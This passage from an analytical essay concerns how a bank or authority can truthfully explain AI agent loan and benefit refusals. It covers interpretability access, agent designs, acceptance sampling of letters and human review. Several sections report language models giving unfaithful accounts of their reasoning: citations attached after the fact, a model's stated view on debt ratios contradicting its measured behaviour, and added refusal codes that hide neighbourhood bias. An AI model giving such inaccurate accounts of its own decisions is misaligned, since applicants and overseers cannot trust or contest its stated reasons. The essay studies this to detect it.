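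For these advances to help explain loan decisions, the methods would have to work on tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers would also have to measure the methods' error rates on long agent runs where the cause of the decision is known, and confirm each finding with an intervention. None of this seems impossible, especially if AI systems do much of the reading. A bank would still face two problems that better science can't solve.

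### Who can look inside

Most of these tools need a model's activations, and a bank that uses a closed model over the internet receives only text. Anthropic (2025) released its circuit-tracing software for open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders, also for open-weight models. A bank that uses Claude can't apply these tools to the model that refused Ms Novak. Running the same prompt through an open model would show how that model decides, which may differ from how Claude decides.

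The supplier could run the test for the bank, but it would be examining its own product, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the internals secret. A contract could require the supplier to test for particular influences, or a regulator could send in an independent examiner. Either would solve the problem of access without making the model public, but someone would have to negotiate the contract or pass a law providing for the examiner.

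Some questions can be answered without looking inside the acting model. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, use small open models to find the source of an action in an agent's record. An investigator might ask which document led to the deduction from Ms Novak's income. A small model compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the deduction, and the software measures which parts of the record most affect the model's preference between the two. Three such models, with another to settle disagreements, identified the right source for 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best large model. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from finding causes inside the acting model. The bank could use the method to find the article, then re-run the agent without it.

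### Why a feature is not a reason

Suppose the bank had full access to the model and wrote to Ms Novak: "A feature associated with unstable employment was active at 0.7 and increased the probability of refusal." The statement could be true, but she would have no way to dispute a number inside the model, whereas she could dispute a claim that her employer is cutting jobs or that the lending policy requires a deduction. The statement would also hardly count as an intelligible explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

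The feature's name is also an interpretation. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responded to texts about law and government in Texas, which had little to do with its role in that sentence. A feature labelled "unstable employment" might also respond to temporary visas, and an applicant who saw only the label would not know that their visa may have affected the decision.

A public authority also has to justify its decision legally, and the cause of a decision may be a bad reason for it or no reason at all. A graph could show how the agent came to treat Mr Horvat's sister as his partner, but it would not give the city a valid ground for refusing the benefit.

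The bank can partly solve this problem by tracing the feature back to the text that activated it. If that text is the news article, the letter should cite the article, and the technical evidence can stay in the file for an authority or a court. In a discrimination case, the legal question may instead be whether a forbidden characteristic influenced the result at all. An intervention on nationality is directly relevant to that question. A court could weigh it like other expert evidence, and the parties could challenge the label, the controls and the number of runs.

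## Building an agent whose reasons can be given, and checking an explanation before it is sent

The bank ran Ms Novak's case 160 times to learn why its agent had refused her. It could have avoided most of that work by building the agent differently. Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. Loredan argues in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that this includes the right to an explanation. On that reading, the bank should decide how it will explain refusals before it decides how much freedom to give the agent.

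### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) would go further and keep models that nobody can understand out of important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that any separate explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, people could understand and use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who receive it cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

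Even an explanation that predicts every result can name the wrong factors. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Because both correlate with race in American data, a formula based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well. A defendant who saw only the formula would wrongly conclude that the model had used his race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. COMPAS, a secret scoring system used in American courts, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three simple rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable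 Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the organisation to show that no interpretable model performs nearly as well.

Evidence from lending is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which combining many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. But *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that a small interpretable model matched a black box on data from the lender Lending Club, using only a few of the available facts.

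The gap is also small in other fields. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report an average AUC on real datasets of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) offers a reason for such results. When the data are noisy, many different models perform about equally well, so some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin's weaker proposal is hard to refuse because a bank can measure the gap on its own past loans.

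Some philosophers reply that accuracy should come first even where there is a gap. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes this argument in medicine, where doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain and where other people's minds are opaque too. The argument has some force in medicine because a patient mainly wants to recover. It is weaker for Ms Novak, who has a legal right to the reasons and needs them to correct a mistake. A slightly more accurate model would not have helped her once it had read the wrong article.

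A better reply is that Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, while an agent reads bank statements and news reports, which a scorecard can't read. But a bank can let an agent read the documents and leave the decision to a scorecard.

### Four ways to build the loan agent

The bank could have given its agent any of four roles.

| Design | What the bank can explain | What it gives up | How it fails |
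|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gathers facts and a fixed rule decides | Each fact and its exact effect | Circumstances nobody wrote into the rule, such as large savings | The agent records a wrong or debatable fact |
| The agent decides but must choose listed reasons, each with a document | A reason and the evidence for it | Reasons missing from the list | The document supports the reason, but the reason didn't cause the refusal |
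| The agent recommends and a person decides | The person's own reasons | Speed, and consistency between reviewers | The person follows the agent or sees only the evidence it selected |
| The agent decides freely and the bank explains the decision afterwards | Whatever the trace and re-runs can establish | Little flexibility, but every explanation takes more work | The bank finds no stable reason, or sends a plausible one |

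With a fixed rule, the agent would fill in a form for Ms Novak: salary 2,400 euros, rent 850, existing loan 160, secure employment "no". The rule would then count 90 per cent of her salary and refuse the loan. She would be no better off at first, because the agent would still judge whether her employment was secure. But the bank could see immediately which entry decided the case and which document it came from. It could also define the entry more narrowly, for example by accepting only a notice of dismissal or a contract that ends during the loan as grounds for "no", in which case the article would not have affected the decision.

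Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested this division of labour on credit reports. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each borrower, such as whether debt on revolving credit exceeded 40 per cent of the limit. A simple formula with a published weight for each answer then made the prediction, and was right 69.0 per cent of the time. When the same model judged the borrowers directly, it was right only 50.7 per cent of the time and classified about four in five as risky, although only half were. The test used three samples of 100 borrowers, and a stronger model might judge better. Still, the transparent design didn't reduce accuracy here.

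The reports in that test were already tables of numbers, so the model had little to interpret. Ms Novak's documents leave more room for error. If the agent gets each of ten facts right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of files will contain at least one wrong fact. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend testing the extraction separately from the final predictions. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that, in insurance, a single model may miss a violation if it has to derive the decisive fact instead of reading it. In lending, a model would similarly have to derive an applicant's average income from irregular freelance work.

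The list of permitted reasons leaves the decision to the agent but makes its reasons easier to check. But the agent may still decide first and look for a supporting document afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the document didn't produce the answer. Similarly, the agent could choose "late payment" from the list for Ms Novak and attach her credit file. Her payment was late, so anyone who checked the file would accept the reason even if it had no effect on the decision.

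Rewarding an agent for correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined three search agents trained this way and found that they attached citations after the fact about as often as the models they were built from. Their training had not rewarded them for citing the passage they actually used.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models assess real American mortgage applications and choose standard codes for each refusal. It measured the overlap with the lenders' codes by dividing the number of codes in common by the number that either had used. If a lender gives two codes and a model gives three, with one in common, the overlap is 0.25. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. That alone doesn't make the models' reasons false, because a model may refuse someone for different reasons than the lender did. More worryingly,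 changing the applicant's neighbourhood from mostly white to mostly minority led three of the four models to add reasons that the lender mostly hadn't given. The effect was small, but it suggests that a list of neutral codes can hide an unlisted influence.

If a person decides, she can give her own reasons and answer for them. The conditions for real human involvement are the same as under Article 22. But the applicant may now need to understand both the agent's recommendation and how the person assessed it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes this as a further obstacle to contesting the decision.

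An agent that decides freely is the hardest to explain, and its own account of its reasons is of limited help. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) asked three small language models how various facts affect repayment, then used SHAP to estimate how those facts affected the models' predictions. Gemma-2-9B answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against a borrower, but SHAP estimated that high ratios moved its predictions in the borrower's favor. The best of the three models was also less accurate than a conventional machine learning model, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.73. These were small models from 2024, and today's would probably do better.

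For ordinary consumer loans, the fixed rule is the best of the four, as long as a person handles the cases it doesn't fit. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a similar mixture on decisions about donated kidneys. Where its simple rules were most certain, they performed almost as well as a black box. The system passed the unresolved cases to the black box, which decided only 70 per cent of them correctly. A bank could likewise let its rule decide clear applications and give the rest to an employee. An agent that decides freely makes more sense for unusual business loans, where no short list of facts is adequate and the sums justify a proper investigation.

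### Agreement among models and formal arguments

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another design specifically for agents, in which several models answer the same question separately. Another model then compares the answers, gives priority to those with wide support and writes the final one. The separate answers remain on file, so an investigator can see where the models disagreed.

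Sample outputs from five applications illustrate the design, and one of them shows a weakness. Three models checked a photograph for gum disease. Only one reported any in the lower jaw, and the final model treated this finding as less reliable because the others hadn't mentioned it. According to the reference observation, all six lower teeth on record were diseased, and the one model had identified every one of them. The final model recommended a second look. The example shows how the design can discount a correct finding because most of the models missed it, though a single case can't establish an error rate.

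Agreement among several models would have helped Ms Novak even less. Every model would have received the same article about the wrong company, so all of them might have concluded that her job was insecure. Jang and Sundar (2026) warn in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that people may treat agreement among agents as proof that a result is credible. Three models can also agree on a refusal for three different reasons, and a summary by a fourth model wouldn't reveal which reason led to the refusal.

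Another proposal presents a decision as a set of competing arguments. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how a program can represent a precedent as one rule for each side and a third that settles which prevails. For the loan, one rule would approve any applicant with at least 150 euros left over. An opposing rule would reduce the income counted for applicants with insecure jobs, and a priority rule would let the reduction prevail if the evidence concerned the applicant's own employer. Ms Novak could then see exactly what to dispute.

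This suits legal disputes, since a good argument can lose to a better one. But the case for it is largely theoretical, and Prajescu and Confalonieri say it still needs testing in real judicial settings. The benefit also depends on whether the program builds the arguments before or after the decision. If it calculates the decision from them, the bank has a fixed rule with room for exceptions. But a diagram of arguments that a language model produces after deciding is only a neater after-the-fact explanation.

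### Assembling one explanation

Whatever the design, somebody has to prepare the letter. For Ms Novak's refusal, the employee would work through seven steps.

1. Find the decisive step. She compares the agent's two calculations and follows the change in the result back to the article at step 7.
2. Draft the reasons. She writes down the insecure job and the deduction. She also lists the late payment and the fraud score, because the model's written reasoning mentions them.
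3. Check each reason against the trace. Beside every sentence she notes the step and document that support it. If the article names a different town from the one on Ms Novak's payslips, she stops here and sends the application for a new decision.
4. Change one input at a time and run the case again. The refusals almost disappear without the article. They continue without the late payment or with a lower fraud score, so she deletes those two reasons.
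5. Remove other people's data. She can attach the public article, but not a fraud report that names other applicants.
6. Put the letter in plain words. "Adverse employment indicator" becomes "we thought your job was insecure". A colleague from another department reads the letter and says what she would do if she had received it.
7. Record the result. The file holds the letter, the supporting steps, the changed inputs, the number of runs, the model version and the name of the person who approved the text.

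Steps 3 and 4 catch different errors. The late payment would pass step 3 and fail step 4, while an invented document would fail step 3 even if the model's decision never changed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks whether a model's assessments agree with the candidate's CV, and makes clear that agreement doesn't establish whether the assessments reflect the model's internal computation.

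If the refusal rests on a credit score, the employee also has to choose a comparison group, because the reasons often depend on comparing the applicant with people who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant whose main reason for refusal became heavy use of revolving credit when the comparison was with successful applicants who had more similar payment problems. Neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed. The bank should choose the comparison group before it sees the reasons, and use the same one for everybody.

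### An acceptance test for the letters

The bank should measure how often this procedure produces a false reason before relying on it. The bank could pick 300 letters at random and have employees who didn't write them repeat steps 3 and 4. Re-running each reason costs 12 euros, so the check would cost 3,600 euros if every letter gave one reason.

Suppose they find no false reason in the 300 letters. If *p* is the share of all the bank's letters that contain a false reason, the chance of drawing 300 without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent. The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of its letters contain a false reason.

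If 6 of the 300 fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9 per cent at the same level of confidence. A bank that refuses 50,000 people a year would be sending about 1,000 false letters, and possibly almost 2,000. Correcting the six letters wouldn't lower that rate, so the bank would have to find out what went wrong, change the procedure and draw a new sample.

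Demanding a perfect sample is strict, because even if only 1 letter in 500 is faulty, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty letter about 45 per cent of the time. The bank could instead decide in advance to check 628 letters and accept up to two faulty ones. That supports the same 1 per cent limit, and a procedure with 1 faulty letter in 500 would pass about 87 per cent of the time. The bank must not keep drawing samples until one passes.

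The error rate can also be higher in one type of case than the average suggests. If the agent searched the web in only 5 per cent of the refusals, the sample contains about 15 letters from those cases. Even if none of the 15 is false, up to 18 per cent of all letters from such cases could be. Since a web search caused Ms Novak's problem, the bank should draw a separate sample of those cases.

The employees will miss some errors too. If they notice only 80 per cent of false reasons, finding none in a sample of 300 letters supports an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent on the share of letters that contain one. The bank can measure how many errors they miss by slipping in letters with known mistakes. It should also include cases where it has planted the decisive input, because a letter can be true in every sentence and still leave out the reason for the decision.

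Automatic quality scores can't replace this work. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether common measures scored them lower. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on a few factors gave the damaged version a better score about two-thirds of the time. A short explanation may therefore score better for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

### Whether explanations help people or persuade them

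An accurate letter can still fail if the reader can't use it. Giving any reason, good or bad, may also make people give up on challenging a decision. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For a larger request, the empty reason worked no better than none. People may therefore read a loan refusal more critically, but many automated decisions are small, and an empty reason may be enough to make people accept those.

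Studies of AI explanations have found similar effects. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its serious mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. This result complicates Rudin's argument, since an interpretable model protects people only if someone notices the error.

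The participants in those two studies were using AI advice, so their position was closer to the bank clerk's than to Ms Novak's. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions. Explanations made the decisions seem fairer in terms of the information given, and a chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. But a bank could make its decisions seem fairer without making it easier for people to find what is wrong with them.

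*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that two popular explanation methods, counterfactuals and LIME, are of limited use to someone who wants to contest a decision rather than meet the system's requirements next time. More detail won't necessarily help either. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than people can review, and cite research in which ordinary users failed to notice an obvious racial bias even when given a clear visual explanation.

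A bank can test whether its refusal letters help people spot mistakes or just persuade them to accept the decision. It could show volunteers letters explaining invented refusals, half of them correct and half mistaken, and ask which they would challenge. Suppose readers of one version of the letters challenge 70 per cent of the mistaken refusals and 20 per cent of the correct ones, while readers of another version challenge 10 per cent of each. Only the first version helps people tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one, although the second would bring the bank fewer complaints.

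### Deciding afresh after a challenge

When Ms Novak writes back that she works for another company, someone at the bank has to decide again. Navaie recommends that this reviewer see the reason and the relevant part of the trace, be able to reverse the outcome, and have that authority on record. He would give the reviewer only the context needed. That protects privacy, but a reviewer who sees only what the agent selected may repeat its mistake.

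To make a new decision, she needs the original application and bank statements, the lending policy, Ms Novak's objection and any new evidence. She should form a view from these before she reads the agent's recommendation, because the studies of AI advice suggest that a fluent explanation would influence her. She then reads the trace to find out what went wrong. Ideally she is not the person who approved the first refusal, and she must be able to grant the loan without that person's permission.

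In this case the work might take 20 minutes. The payslips name the employer and its town, the article names another town, and nothing else suggests that the job is insecure. Ms Novak meets the bank's requirement on her full salary. The reviewer approves the loan and explains why in two sentences. If the reviewer had refused the loan again, her letter would have had to answer the objection, not just repeat the earlier reasons.

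Navaie would also measure how often reviewers reverse decisions and how long people wait. These figures cover only people who challenge a decision. If reviewers reverse 30 of 100 challenged refusals, the bank should also have them review 100 unchallenged refusals. Finding ten mistakes there would mean many people are accepting wrong decisions, either because the letters persuade them or they lack the time to object.

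### When the bank can't find a true explanation

Sometimes the procedure will produce no answer. The agent may refuse the unchanged file in 10 of 20 runs, the supplier may have retired the model, or the trace may lack the document that mattered. In these cases, the employee shouldn't send the most plausible reason in the file, because the applicant might spend months correcting something that never affected the result.

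The bank should instead withdraw the refusal and have a person or a fixed rule decide the application from the documents, so that it can state the reasons for the decision. The letter could read: "An AI system refused your application. We could not establish why, so we have withdrawn that decision. An employee has now assessed your application and approved it." If the employee refuses the application, the letter gives her reasons and presents them as new.

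A new decision doesn't make the old one lawful, and it may come too late for someone who needed the money in the meantime. A public authority that finds Mr Horvat eligible after all should pay his housing benefit from the date he first qualified. The bank should also count the refusals it can't explain. If there are 50 in 1,000, it needs staff for 50 fresh decisions, and it should stop letting the agent decide applications of that type until it has found the cause.
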